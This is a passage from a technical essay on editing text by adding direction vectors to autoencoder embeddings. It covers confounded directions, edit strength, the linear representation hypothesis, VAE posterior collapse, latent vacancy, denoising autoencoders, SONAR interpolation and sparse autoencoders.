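The formula for v captures every average difference between the two groups, including unintended ones. If the short examples are also mostly negative, length is confounded with sentiment, and the "shorter" direction will include negative sentiment.

Suppose 80% of the short examples and 30% of the long ones are negative. Let the first coordinate measure brevity and the second negativity, with short and long texts 1 apart on the first and negative and positive texts 1 apart on the second. The group averages then differ by 1 in brevity and by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 in negativity, so v is (1, 0.5). When v is rescaled to length 1, its dot product with the negative direction is 0.45. Moving an embedding along v might therefore make the text more negative as well as shorter, turning "The soup was lukewarm, but the waiter apologised and brought another"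 into "Awful soup".

Adding more examples from the same source reduces random error, but the gap in negativity would still be 0.5 with a million reviews. Training a classifier on the same texts does not solve the problem either, because the classifier can use sentiment wherever that helps predict the labels.

Balancing the groups helps. If half the short texts and half the long texts are negative, the second coordinate of v drops to zero. But balancing only works for attributes someone has labeled. Matched pairs can also cancel unlabeled attributes, because each text appears in both groups in different forms. A long complaint about a soup and its shortened version have the same sentiment and subject, so those attributes cancel within the pair.

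Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, edit the embedding of a text prompt before an image generator uses it. When their examples paired young women with old men, adding the "age" direction changed a person's gender as well as their age. They then had a language model write pairs such as "young person" and "old person", and averaged only the vectors of the words that expressed the attribute. The resulting edit changed age with less effect on gender. Someone using a single-vector text autoencoder can use the same pairs but cannot select the vectors of individual words, because the encoder pools all the token states into one vector.

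The pairs can be biased. A language model asked to shorten a thousand reviews may tend to cut polite phrases, and every pair would then contain the same small shift toward bluntness. Averaging would preserve that shift in v. It makes sense to check for such shifts before using v, by projecting it onto the directions of a few other attributes and reading some of the pairs.

If v does overlap an unwanted unit direction u, we can subtract the overlap:

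v′ = v − (v·u)u

In the example above, this turns (1, 0.5) back into (1, 0). But the correction is only as accurate as u. If the "negative" direction came from long complaints, it also contains length, and subtracting it will remove some of the change we wanted.

### How far to move

The meaning of α depends on the length of v. If v is an unscaled mean difference, α = 1 moves a text by the difference between the group averages, as in the experiments by Shen and colleagues. If v has been rescaled to length 1, α is the distance moved. The same α may therefore produce a much larger edit in one paper than in another.

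Rescaling the embedding also complicates the choice of how far to move. Linus Lee's Bottleneck T5 scales every edited embedding back to length 1. When z and v are perpendicular and both have length 1, this means dividing z + αv by √(1 + α²).

Let v be the "shorter" direction, and suppose it overlaps the "negative" direction u by 0.3. Suppose also that z starts at 0 along both, and at 0.4 along a "formal" direction that is perpendicular to v. After rescaling, the embedding has these values:

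| α | Cosine similarity to the original | Along "shorter" | Along "negative" | Along "formal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

Most of the movement toward "shorter" happens at low values of α. The first unit adds 0.71, while the third adds only about 0.06. Similarity to the original keeps falling, so raising α from 2 to 3 loses more of the source text without making it much shorter.

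The side effect on sentiment is 0.3 times the intended change at every strength α, so lowering α shrinks both by the same factor. Without rescaling, the shift toward "negative" at α = 3 would be 0.9.

Formality falls by two thirds, even though its direction is perpendicular to v, because the model rescales the embedding to length 1 after the move. Without rescaling, moving along v would leave the components in perpendicular directions unchanged. With it, everything the embedding encodes about the original text shrinks by the same factor, including names and dates.

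These numbers also depend on where the text starts. After an edit at α = 1, the embedding's cosine similarity with the original is 0.81 if z started at 0.3 along "shorter", but 0.59 if it started at −0.3. The same α therefore changes a long text more than a short one. A program could instead choose a target value along v and calculate the α each text needs to reach it.

An α of 1 is probably a very large edit in 1,024 dimensions, where two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of only about 0.03. Real texts vary more than that along a real attribute, but a dot product of 0.71 may still lie far outside the range of the decoder's training data. Keeping the cosine similarity above 0.9 requires an α below 0.48, and even then names and dates can change, as they did in Vec2Text's near misses.

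The spread of real texts along v is a more direct guide. If nearly all of them lie between −0.2 and 0.3, there is little reason to expect sensible output at 0.7. For image prompts, Ekin and Gandelsman automated the choice with a search that generates images at several strengths and keeps those whose distance from the unedited image falls within set limits. Whatever the method, the strength should be fixed before scoring the test texts, because picking the best-looking result afterwards makes an edit seem more reliable than it is.

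### What the 83.4% result measured

*Towards Generating Long and Coherent Text with Multi-Level Latent Variable Models* (2019) uses the mean-difference method to turn negative Yelp reviews positive. Its model is a variational autoencoder, whose encoder maps each text to a small cloud of possible points instead of a single point. In the decoder, one network produces a plan vector for each sentence, and another turns each plan into words.

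The paper's direction is the average of the positive reviews in its training data minus the average of the negative ones, with each review represented by one point drawn from its cloud. When this vector was added to the embeddings of 1,000 randomly chosen negative reviews and the results were decoded, a separate classifier judged 83.4% of the outputs positive. The classifier was right on 94.2% of ordinary test reviews.

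That is convincing evidence that moving along the vector changes the sentiment of the decoder's output, because the classifier's errors are too rare to explain the result. But a program that ignored its input and printed the same positive review every time could have scored 100%.

The paper's example comes uncomfortably close to this. In the original review, the reviewer wants to like a vegetarian- and vegan-friendly restaurant and praises the sangria, but finds the food disappointing, even the chips and salsa. In the edited version, the reviewer calls the restaurant a favourite in Vegas, recommends the pork belly and describes the staff as "very friendly", a phrase that may be left over from "vegan friendly".

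The sentiment direction may not be the only reason the edits were unfaithful. The paper reports a Kullback–Leibler divergence for each model, which is an upper limit on how much information the embedding carries about the text on average. On Yelp, it was 6.8 nats for the better of the two multi-level models, or about 10 bits, which is enough to pick one out of roughly 900 possibilities. Ten bits can record that a review complains about restaurant food, but not also the salsa, the sangria and the vegan menu, so even a perfect sentiment direction could not have produced a faithful edit.

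The 83.4% figure has no α = 0 baseline for comparison. It also covers only one value of α and only the change from negative to positive, so it doesn't show how the trade-off between sentiment and content varies with α.

### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of their internal vectors, which would explain why adding a single vector can change an attribute of a text. A 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues made the phrase popular in machine learning. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Most of these papers use the hypothesis as an assumption to justify a method, and few test it.

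Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version, in which all the features a network uses are linear. For example, some language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday then points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector means "one day later". An edit that moved every date in a diary forward by a day could not use the same direction for all of them.

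The weak version is that some features are linear. Any single example supports it, and Lee and colleagues object that no counterexample can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the feature wasn't one of the "some". They propose that each claim specify a model, a place in the model, a feature, a set of texts and the maximum error allowed for a linear readout.

Whether a search for a direction succeeds can depend on how the feature is defined. In one study, researchers trained a network on move sequences from the board game Othello and then tried to read the board from its internal vectors. A linear classifier trained to identify black and white discs was right only 62–75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classifier was trained to identify the current player's discs and the opponent's instead. Similarly, in text editing, a search for a "formal" direction might fail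 even when a direction for "more formal than usual for an email" exists.

In another version of the hypothesis, due to Kiho Park and colleagues, the differences between counterfactual pairs for a concept lie in a shared subspace, a linear classifier can measure the concept, and adding a vector can also change it. They showed that a suitable definition of the dot product, which they call the causal inner product, unifies these claims. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains that, under this definition, concepts that can vary independently have perpendicular directions, so in the ideal case changing one does not affect another.

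That would satisfy the condition that an edit leave other attributes alone. But the theory applies only to a language model's last layer, just before it predicts a word, and not to a text autoencoder's embedding. Perpendicularity is also weaker evidence than it seems, because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same. For example, stretching a space along one axis doesn't affect how well a linear classifier can detect an attribute, because its weights can be adjusted to compensate. But stretching changes the angles between directions, so two attributes that were perpendicular may no longer be. Someone who claims that sentiment and length are independent directions therefore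 has to say how they are measuring angles.

Sentiment is one of the better-supported cases. According to Lee and colleagues, Curt Tigges and colleagues found a linear representation of movie-review sentiment in GPT-2 small and two larger models from the Pythia family. Other researchers shifted the output of four language models from negative to positive by adding a vector to their internal states. Sentiment was easiest to read and to change in the middle layers, and both became harder toward the last layer.

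These results make it more plausible that a text autoencoder would have a sentiment direction, since several models trained on ordinary text have developed one, but they don't establish it. The vectors in those experiments are internal states of a model that can still use names and facts from the preceding words as it writes, whereas a decoder that works from a single embedding has to recover them from that embedding. The studies also test movie reviews and similar texts, so they don't show whether the same direction would work on a hospital note.

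### Why reading an attribute is not enough

Even if a classifier detects pessimism in embeddings with 95% accuracy, moving an embedding along the classifier's direction may not change how pessimistic the output text is. Lee and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. The first is that the model forms embeddings from which a linear function can read the attribute. The second is that the rest of the model relies on that part of the embedding when it produces its output.

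A classifier can detect an attribute from an embedding even if moving the embedding along the direction it uses doesn't change the decoded text. Suppose an embedding has three numbers, the second and third both rise with pessimism, and the decoder uses only the first two. A classifier could predict pessimism perfectly from the third number, but changing that number would leave the output unchanged. This seems less likely in an autoencoder, where the encoder and decoder train together, than in a search model with a decoder added afterwards. A search model can store information that helps with ranking but that the later decoder never learns to use.

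The restaurant reviews show a different failure, in which moving along the classifier's direction does change the decoded text as intended but also causes an unwanted change in length. A direction can also work for small steps but, with larger ones, take the embedding to a region where the decoder produces nonsense. The classifier's score can't be used to detect this, because it keeps rising linearly however far the embedding moves.

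*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) cites a 2025 result that when a concept is represented linearly, the logarithm of its probability rises in proportion to α, the strength of the added vector. Each extra unit of α then multiplies the probability by the same factor. The effects are less clear when the geometry isn't linear. This suggests testing a text autoencoder by taking texts that weren't used to compute v, decoding them at several values of α starting from zero, and checking whether the attribute increases steadily while the rest of the text stays the same.

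## Why early text spaces were hard to edit

Moving an embedding in a well-chosen direction is useless if the decoder can't turn the result into sensible text. This was a major obstacle from about 2015 to 2022. Researchers could train autoencoders that reproduced short sentences almost perfectly, but when they moved a sentence's embedding, the decoder often produced broken or unrelated text.

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) show in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* that an ordinary autoencoder can produce ungrammatical text from points between two sentence embeddings. They decoded points on the line between "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and "horses are my favorite animal", and got "horses are to buy any groceries" and "horses the favorite any animal". Training had rewarded the decoder only for rebuilding real sentences from their own embeddings, so the loss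 did not cover the points in between.

### Variational autoencoders and posterior collapse

Their remedy was the variational autoencoder, a design that had already worked on images. Its encoder describes the cloud of points for each text by a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate. Training picks a random point z from the cloud, and the decoder has to rebuild the text from wherever that point happens to be. The decoder therefore gets practice on the area around each embedding as well as its centre. The loss has two terms:

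L = −E[log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the usual reconstruction loss, averaged over points drawn from the text's cloud, q(z|x). The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the cloud differs from a fixed reference distribution p(z), usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. Without this term the encoder would shrink every cloud to a point and become an ordinary autoencoder again. For a single coordinate the term equals

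½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The KL penalty on a coordinate is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, but if every text has these values, the coordinate carries no information about the text. A coordinate with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 carries a lot of information and adds 3.8 to the loss. Using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction loss by more than 3.8.

Storing information in z is often not worthwhile, because a text decoder also receives the preceding words. Early in training, z is mostly noise, so the decoder learns to predict from those words instead. The encoder then gains nothing by departing from the reference distribution, and it ends up producing the same distribution for every text. This is called posterior collapse, after the approximate posterior q(z|x). It tends to be permanent, since a decoder that ignores z sends almost no training signal back to the encoder. Bowman and colleagues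 found that nearly all straightforward training runs ended this way. Image models of the time largely avoided collapse because their decoders predicted each pixel independently and needed z to coordinate the pixels.

A collapsed model can't be used to edit text, because moving z doesn't change the output, and the output is unrelated to the source text even before the edit.

Bowman and colleagues used two countermeasures. In KL annealing, they multiplied the second term by a weight that rose from 0 to 1 during training, so the encoder could start storing information while the penalty was still small. In word dropout, they hid some of the preceding words from the decoder, which made z more useful. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) notes that annealing must normally be combined with word dropout or early stopping, because otherwise the divergence still falls to zero once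 the weight reaches 1.

Even with these measures, their model of newspaper sentences had an average divergence of only 2 nats, enough to sort sentences into roughly seven kinds. When they hid all the preceding words from the decoder, the divergence rose to 15 nats, but a decoder that can't see the preceding words writes badly. A version trained on novels produced "i i hear some of of of".

The resulting space was much smoother. A path between two random points went from "he was silent for a long moment" through "it was quiet for a moment" and "it was dark and cold" to "it was my turn", and every sentence on it was grammatical. But the model reproduced its input poorly. It turned "we looked out at the setting sun" into "they were laughing at the same time", which shares only the original's word count and the "at the" in the middle. The embeddings mostly encoded syntax, and sentences with opposite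 sentiment, such as "the pain was unbearable" and "the thought made me smile", could lie close together. Despite its smooth paths, such a space is no use for edits that need to preserve a sentence's content.

Later researchers often weakened the divergence term permanently by multiplying it by a number β below 1, which gives a β-VAE. This makes reconstruction more accurate but the space less smooth. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) found that with a weight of 0.001 the model behaved like an ordinary autoencoder, and that models with better reconstruction scores typically generated worse sentences from random points. Shen and colleagues tested the whole range of β on Yelp sentences. At β = 1 the reconstruction BLEU was close to 0. With word dropout added, their best score was 12.8.

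### Vacant regions

Avoiding collapse leaves a different problem, which *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision* (Xu, Cheung and Cao, 2019) calls latent vacancy. The clouds of all the training texts combine to form the aggregated posterior, which is the distribution of points on which the decoder has trained. This distribution can have holes. The decoder might still produce good text from a point in a hole, but nothing in its training makes that likely.

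Researchers trained a β-VAE with 80 coordinates on Yelp reviews, with extra training for the encoder to prevent collapse. One coordinate alone predicted sentiment with about 75% accuracy, while the others were near chance, so changing that coordinate seemed likely to change a review's sentiment. The researchers then moved it by one or two standard deviations, or to the most extreme value in the training data.

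The smallest move turned "the pizza is offered without toppings and it's lacking in flavor" into another complaint, this time about a lack of "pittsburgh sauce". The largest move produced "the service is a great cut and the food is top notch in charlotte", which has the right sentiment but no longer mentions pizza.

Setting a coordinate to a value that occurred in training can still move the embedding outside the region the training texts covered. For example, if the highest sentiment values occur only in short, enthusiastic reviews of the service, giving one of those values to a long complaint about toppings produces a combination of coordinates that no training text had.

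Xu and colleagues checked this by estimating the density of the aggregated posterior at the embeddings of 1,000 test sentences, before and after each move. The density fell more with larger moves. They also used the mapper algorithm, which groups nearby points and draws a graph of how the groups connect. The dense part of the space formed one connected piece for a β-VAE trained on images, but broke into many pieces for text at every level of detail they tried.

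This evidence is suggestive, but a bigger step lowers the density and damages the text at the same time, so it doesn't prove that one causes the other. Their proposed repair is a more direct test. They split the embedding into 64 ordinary coordinates, meant for wording and detail, and 16 for broad attributes such as sentiment, and they restricted where the mean of the 16 could lie:

μ = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃, with p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1

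The p's are weights between 0 and 1 that the encoder calculates for each text. The e's are learned vectors that an additional loss keeps perpendicular. The mean therefore always lies in a triangle whose corners are e₁, e₂ and e₃. Another loss spreads the texts out to fill the triangle. Xu and colleagues used ten positive and ten negative sentences to find out which corner matched each sentiment. To edit a review, they replaced its 16 attribute coordinates with those of the corner for the opposite sentiment. Because the target is always in the triangle, an edit can't overshoot into a region without texts.

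| Model and edit | Requested sentiment | BLEU with the source |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, one standard deviation | 26.8% | 27.9 |
| β-VAE, two standard deviations | 57.5% | 11.7 |
| β-VAE, most extreme value | 88.1% | 4.6 |
| Triangle model | 60.2% | 33.7 |
| Triangle model without the filling loss | 12.3% | 49.3 |
| Triangle model without the perpendicularity loss | 10.8% | 33.3 |

At about the same success rate on sentiment, the triangle model kept nearly three times as much overlap with the source as the β-VAE. Some of this improvement probably comes from splitting the embedding, because the edit doesn't change the 64 detail coordinates. The model trained without the filling loss is better evidence for the vacancy explanation. It has the same split and triangle, but the training texts left much of the triangle empty, and moving to a corner changed the sentiment only 12.3% of the time. Its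 high BLEU shows that the decoder mostly reproduced the source, so an unfamiliar vector can leave the text nearly unchanged rather than produce nonsense.

The outputs were still uneven. On Amazon reviews, "because it s made of cast iron, scorching is minimized" became "because it s made of cast iron, vomitting". In a separate experiment on news, the model found four topics without labels, and Xu and colleagues switched from one topic's corner to another halfway through generating a sentence. A sentence that began with a federal judge and an appeals court ended fluently with an antitrust case against Microsoft. This is impressive for generation, but the experiment had no source text whose content the model had to preserve.

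### Similar sentences in distant places

A space without holes can still be badly organised. Shen and colleagues studied the adversarial autoencoder, which fills its space using a third network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell the embeddings of real texts from random points drawn from a bell curve, and the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. This trains the decoder throughout the region where the random points lie, but it doesn't control which sentence goes where.

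One experiment used artificial data with an obvious structure. The data came from five random strings of 50 zeros and ones, with 100 variants of each, created by flipping each digit with a probability of 0.2. An adversarial autoencoder with two-dimensional embeddings learned to reconstruct all 500 variants perfectly, but variants of different strings were mixed together in its latent space.

They explain this with a theorem. If the encoder can learn any assignment of training texts to the available points, then every one-to-one assignment allows the same best reconstruction loss. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't require similar texts to be close together, and a tiny step in the space can lead from a complaint about soup to praise for a car wash.

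Real networks do not arrange sentences entirely arbitrarily, and some order arises on its own. Still, in the adversarial autoencoder's space, the five nearest neighbours of "my waitress katie was fantastic, attentive and personable" included a sentence about a cashier who "did not smile" and another about a crab sandwich that was "bland and forgettable".

Corrupting the input changes the incentives. Suppose we delete words at random, so that "The soup was cold" and "The soup was salty" can both become "The soup was". The encoder must give this fragment one point, and from there the decoder has to assign a fair probability to both full sentences. Shen and colleagues assume that these probabilities can change only so fast across the space:

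|log p(x|z₁) − log p(x|z₂)| ≤ L‖z₁ − z₂‖

Here L is a fixed limit on the steepness. A decoder under this limit can't easily treat two neighbouring points as completely different, so it does best when texts that corruption can mix up are close together and texts that corruption never mixes up are far apart. For four sentences that form two similar pairs, Shen and colleagues prove that the best assignment puts the two sentences in each pair at adjacent points. For larger clusters they prove a weaker result, an upper limit on how well the model can do, which improves as the clusters move apart.

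On the artificial strings, the denoising autoencoder kept the five families separate and still reconstructed every string. A second test, on Yelp, measured how many of each sentence's ten nearest neighbours by word edits were also neighbours in latent space. The denoising model had 1.5 to 2 times as many as the plain one. This measure somewhat favours the denoising model, because training with deleted words teaches it to treat sentences that differ by a few word edits as similar.

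The editing experiments are a fairer test. They changed a sentence's tense by adding or subtracting, once, the mean difference between the embeddings of 100 past-tense and 100 present-tense sentences. A parser checked the tense of the output. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, so lower values mean more fluent sentences.

| Model | Correct tense | BLEU with the source | Perplexity |
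|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial autoencoder | 9.7% | 82.2 | 37.4 |
| The same with noise added to the embedding | 43.6% | 37.5 | 55.8 |
| β-VAE | 49.0% | 43.5 | 44.4 |
| Adversarially regularised autoencoder | 17.2% | 55.7 | 59.1 |
| Denoising adversarial autoencoder | 50.3% | 54.3 | 32.0 |

The plain adversarial autoencoder had the highest BLEU score because it hardly changed the sentences. The denoising model and the β-VAE changed the tense about equally often, but the denoising model preserved more of the original sentence and its output was more fluent. Given "i enjoy hanging out in their hookah lounge", the denoising model changed only "enjoy" to "enjoyed", while the β-VAE produced "i made up out in the backyard springs salad".

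Human judges compared how well the denoising model and the β-VAE changed the tense of 200 sentences. After excluding 34 cases marked not applicable, 166 remained. The denoising model succeeded on 44.6% of these, about 14 percentage points more than the β-VAE, and both models failed on 67 (40%). Tense is one of the easiest edits, since it often requires changing only one word.

Shen and colleagues compared the denoising model with the plain adversarial autoencoder on sentiment editing. Adding the sentiment vector once, one and a half times and twice gave the plain model success rates of 7.2%, 25.1% and 57.5%, while BLEU fell from 86.0 to 59.6 to 27.4. The denoising model reached 91.8% at double strength, but the same multiple of the vector is a much stronger edit in its space. Linear interpolation between its results at the two lower strengths gives an estimated BLEU of about 28 at a 57.5%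 success rate, nearly the same as the plain model's 27.4.

At that success rate, the plain model's perplexity was 139.8 and the denoising model's would be about 48, so denoising evidently helped the decoder write fluent sentences from moved embeddings. On these figures, though, it did little to keep more of the original wording when the sentiment changed. A model that Tianxiao Shen and others trained with sentiment labels in 2017 reached a success rate of 81.7% with a BLEU of 12.4, so labels didn't solve that problem either.

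### What counts as similar

The adversarially regularised autoencoder in the tense table comes from *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* (2018). Zhao, Kim and colleagues first tried a variational autoencoder, which did not use its embeddings, and an adversarial autoencoder, which generated the same samples repeatedly. They concluded that a fixed bell curve was too rigid a target for the embeddings. In their model, a generator network learns the target distribution while the encoder learns to match it.

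They tested its smoothness by swapping words. They scrambled a sentence with k swaps, encoded the result, and measured the decoder's loss on the original sentence. With no swaps, an ordinary autoencoder had a lower loss than the model being tested, 1.06 against 2.19. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 35% and 11% for an exact copy. After one swap, the ordinary autoencoder had the higher loss, 4.51 against 4.07, and after four the gap had widened to 9.97 against 7.47.

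The regularised model restored the scrambled "A woman sunglasses wearing" to "A woman wearing sunglasses", whereas the ordinary model produced "A woman sunglasses wearing sunglasses". But the regularised model also turned a scrambled version of "Pets galloping down the street" into "Pets congregate down the street near a ravine". It had learned to produce natural sentences, which could differ from the original.

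Zhao and colleagues also added offset vectors to change a subject, verb or modifier in sentences the model had generated. They report success rates of 85% to 92% for "walking", "man", "two", "dog" and "standing", and 70% for "several". The test was lenient, because an edit counted as successful if the desired change appeared in at least one of 100 random decodings. A user who decodes once would see the change much less often.

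The two groups also disagree about how well this model organises its space. Zhao and colleagues found that sentences within five word edits of each other had embeddings with high cosine similarity, higher than in an ordinary autoencoder. Shen and colleagues found that less than 1% of a sentence's nearest neighbours by word edits were also its neighbours in the latent space. Both findings can be true if the model crowds all its embeddings into a narrow region, because similar sentences will then be close together, but so will unrelated ones. Editing requires similar sentences to be closer together than unrelated ones.

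Zhao and colleagues changed sentiment and topic without using directions. They trained the encoder to hide the attribute from a classifier, and gave each class its own decoder. Human judges found that decoding a positive review with the negative decoder changed its sentiment in 74% of cases. Topic was harder to change. For example, a science question about event horizons and black holes became "what is your favorite sitcom with adam sandler?" This approach doesn't require the decoder to handle a moved embedding, but it gives no control over how much the attribute changes, and each new attribute needs new training.

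*Towards Robust and Semantically Organised Latent Representations for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* identifies a more specific weakness of word deletion. "The food was good" and "The food was bad" differ in one word, so deletion can turn both into "The food was", and training then pulls their embeddings together. This is a problem for sentiment editing, because the two sentences have opposite sentiments and should be far apart.

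The paper's alternative is to add noise to each input word's vector. The noise points in a random direction, and its length is s times that of the word vector, where s is drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation ζ/3. The setting ζ therefore controls how far a word can drift. The noise is meant to move "good" toward "great" more readily than toward "bad", but this isn't guaranteed. Bowman and colleagues point out that "good" and "bad" appear in such similar contexts that their vectors are often close too.

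The idea worked on a set of 1,950 artificial sentences. The paper counts "the man said the pasta is spicy" as a complaint. In the word-deletion model, its nearest neighbours included versions where the pasta was good or wonderful. In the new model, its five nearest neighbours were all complaints.

The paper compares its new autoencoder, which adds noise to word vectors, with the word-deletion model, a model that adds noise to the embedding, and a β-VAE. It reports that the new model did best on a varied set of editing tasks. For the new model and the word-deletion model, it also measures how many neighbours, on average, must be checked to find a sentence with a different label. A higher count means that the space groups sentences by that attribute more consistently. On Yelp sentiment, the count was 5.9 with word deletion and 6.5 with word-vector noise. Both are well above the 2 expected from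 a random arrangement of equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, but the difference between them is small.

The new noise raised the count on five of the seven datasets and lowered it on two, including tense, where it fell from 8.8 to 5.4. Choosing how to corrupt the input means choosing which differences between texts the space should treat as minor, and the choice that suits sentiment may not suit tense.

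### Interpolation in SONAR

Newer spaces produce much more readable text between sentences. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, use Meta's SONAR as part of a method for checking whether statements agree with a collection of documents. To see whether SONAR suited the purpose, they decoded five evenly spaced points between "I like to run in the park" and "I like to walk in the library". The results were, in order:

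1. I like to run in the park.
2. I like to run in the park.
3. I like to walk in the park.
4. I like to walk in the library.
5. I like to walk in the library.

Every sentence makes sense, which would have been remarkable in 2015. The comparison with the groceries and horses example isn't quite fair, because these two sentences have the same structure and differ in two words. SONAR also had far more training data and a larger decoder than the early models. Its decoder was given extra training on points between a sentence and its translation, which should help if the vacant-region account is right. But no experiment here separates the effect of that training from the effect of scale.

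The text changes in jumps. A quarter of the way along, the text is unchanged. At the halfway point "run" has become "walk", and at three quarters the park has become a library. In another example, a restaurant with terrible food and slow service changes into one with excellent food and prompt service. The midpoint describes excellent food and slow service, but a writer who moves a review halfway from negative to positive probably wants a lukewarm one.

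SONAR can still produce broken sentences, as the early models did, when it decodes a point away from the straight line between two sentence embeddings. When Kersting and colleagues picked a random point around the midpoint of two long sentences about planning a journey, the decoder produced text about obstacle arrangements that were "consequently timeless and resulted in the ultimate failure".

Small steps can also change facts while the sentence stays fluent. Kersting and colleagues added random noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.001 per coordinate, to the embedding of a sentence that put some costs at $29 million, within a range of $7.7 million to $87 million. All ten noisy versions kept the $29 million but got the range wrong. Several gave $77 to $87 million, others gave $7.7 to $8.7 million, and one gave $7,700 to $8,700. Kersting and colleagues don't show a decoding without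 noise, so SONAR might have got the range wrong anyway. But the errors differed between versions, so the noise clearly affected the figures.

A change of meaning can also move an embedding only slightly. Kersting and colleagues took a long sentence saying that funding "may be available" and edited it in two ways. Changing the phrase to "may not be available" moved the embedding less than adding harmless emphasis with "may very well be available". The cosine similarity to the original was 0.98 for the negation and 0.96 for the emphasis.

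### Why a perfectly smooth dial is impossible

Better training can make the jumps smaller and more sensible, but it can't remove them. If the decoder always returns the most probable text, an edited text is

x′ = argmaxₓ p(x | z + αv)

Zhao and colleagues describe decoding this way, and approximate it by choosing the most probable word at each step. Either way, the output comes from a finite list. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a limit of 15 words, there are about 10⁶⁰ possible texts. The strength α varies continuously, so as it increases, the output must stay the same for a while and then switch to a different text, because there is no text a thousandth of the way from "run" to "walk". An image can change much more gradually, since a program can brighten each pixel by an amount too small to see.

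The word probabilities can change smoothly even when the text does not. Suppose "run" starts out far more probable than "walk", and the gap gradually shrinks as α rises. The reader sees "run" until "walk" becomes more probable, and then sees "walk" instead.

The limit L on the decoder's steepness sets a minimum distance the embedding must move before the output can change. Let g be the gap in log-probability between the current text and the next most likely one. A step of length d can lower the current text's log-probability by at most Ld and raise the other's by at most Ld, so the output can't change until d reaches g/(2L). If the decoder gives the current text a probability of 0.9 and the next most likely text 0.05, g is about 2.9. At equal steepness, a decoder that is more certain of its reconstruction needs a larger step before its output can change.

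In the adversarial autoencoder of Shen and colleagues, adding the sentiment vector to "the food is entirely tasteless and slimy" did not give a usable edit at any strength they tried. It had no effect at normal strength or at one and a half times normal, and at double strength the output was "the food is entirely and beef".

Random sampling hides the jumps without removing them. Near the switching point, the decoder might produce "run" in half of its samples and "walk" in the other half. The proportion would change smoothly with α, but each output would still contain one word or the other. For the same reason, the average length of a thousand edited reviews can fall steadily as α rises, while each review stays unchanged and then suddenly loses a clause.

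How much the jumps matter depends on the text and the attribute. A 200-word paragraph can get shorter a word or two at a time, which may be smooth enough in practice, whereas "The soup was cold" has hardly any shorter versions. Changing one word can also change the words after it, because the decoder chooses each word based on the ones before it. If the opening changes from "The soup" to "Our waiter", the rest of the sentence has to change too, however small the step in α.

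## Features found without labels, and their side effects

Someone has to choose an attribute and sort examples by it before computing a mean-difference direction. In a project called Prism, Linus Lee instead trained a second network to find directions in the embeddings of his Bottleneck T5 models, then had GPT-4 label them. He did most of the work between December 2023 and February 2024, and ended up with thousands of labelled directions, including ones for French, railways and sentences that begin with "Despite". *A notebook for seeing with language models*, the text of a talk he gave in July 2024, presents Prism as a way to break documents into concepts and edit the documents by changing those concepts.

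Having thousands of directions makes it harder to edit one attribute without changing others, because the directions have to share about a thousand dimensions.

### Superposition

A space with 1,024 dimensions has only 1,024 mutually perpendicular directions, but texts differ in far more ways than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, neural networks represent these attributes with overlapping directions. This works because any one text has only a few of the possible attributes.

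Suppose we want to represent three features in a plane. We can place their directions 120 degrees apart, so that any two have a dot product of −0.5. If a text has only the first feature, with a value of 1, its projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative numbers with zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct values. If a text has the first two features, each with a value of 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half their true value. The scheme is accurate as long as features rarely occur together.

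Features that often occur together may also overlap. Lee's example is discussion of economics and mentions of the US government. If a model confuses the two slightly, its output will probably still make sense, so the model can save space by giving them similar directions. But an edit meant to add only mentions of the government will then add some discussion of economics too.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

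A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the overlapping features. It takes an embedding z, converts it into a much longer list of feature values f, and rebuilds the embedding from that list:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(z − b_d) + bₑ)

ẑ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder subtracts an offset, b_d, which acts as a typical embedding. Each row of Wₑ then measures one feature. Adding bₑ shifts that measurement, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so bₑ sets how strong the evidence must be before the feature becomes active. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, wᵢ. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's value, sums the results and adds b_d back. The output is an embedding, so Bottleneck T5 is still needed to turn it into text.

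Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all the embeddings:

L = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the original embedding and the rebuilt one. The second is the sum of the feature values, multiplied by a number λ that Lee chose. Without this penalty, the network could use thousands of features for every text, and none would need to mean anything in particular. The penalty also makes the values of active features too small. If a single feature with a direction of length 1 should have a value of 1, giving it a value of f produces a loss of (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. At λ = 0.2, the feature's value is 0.9.

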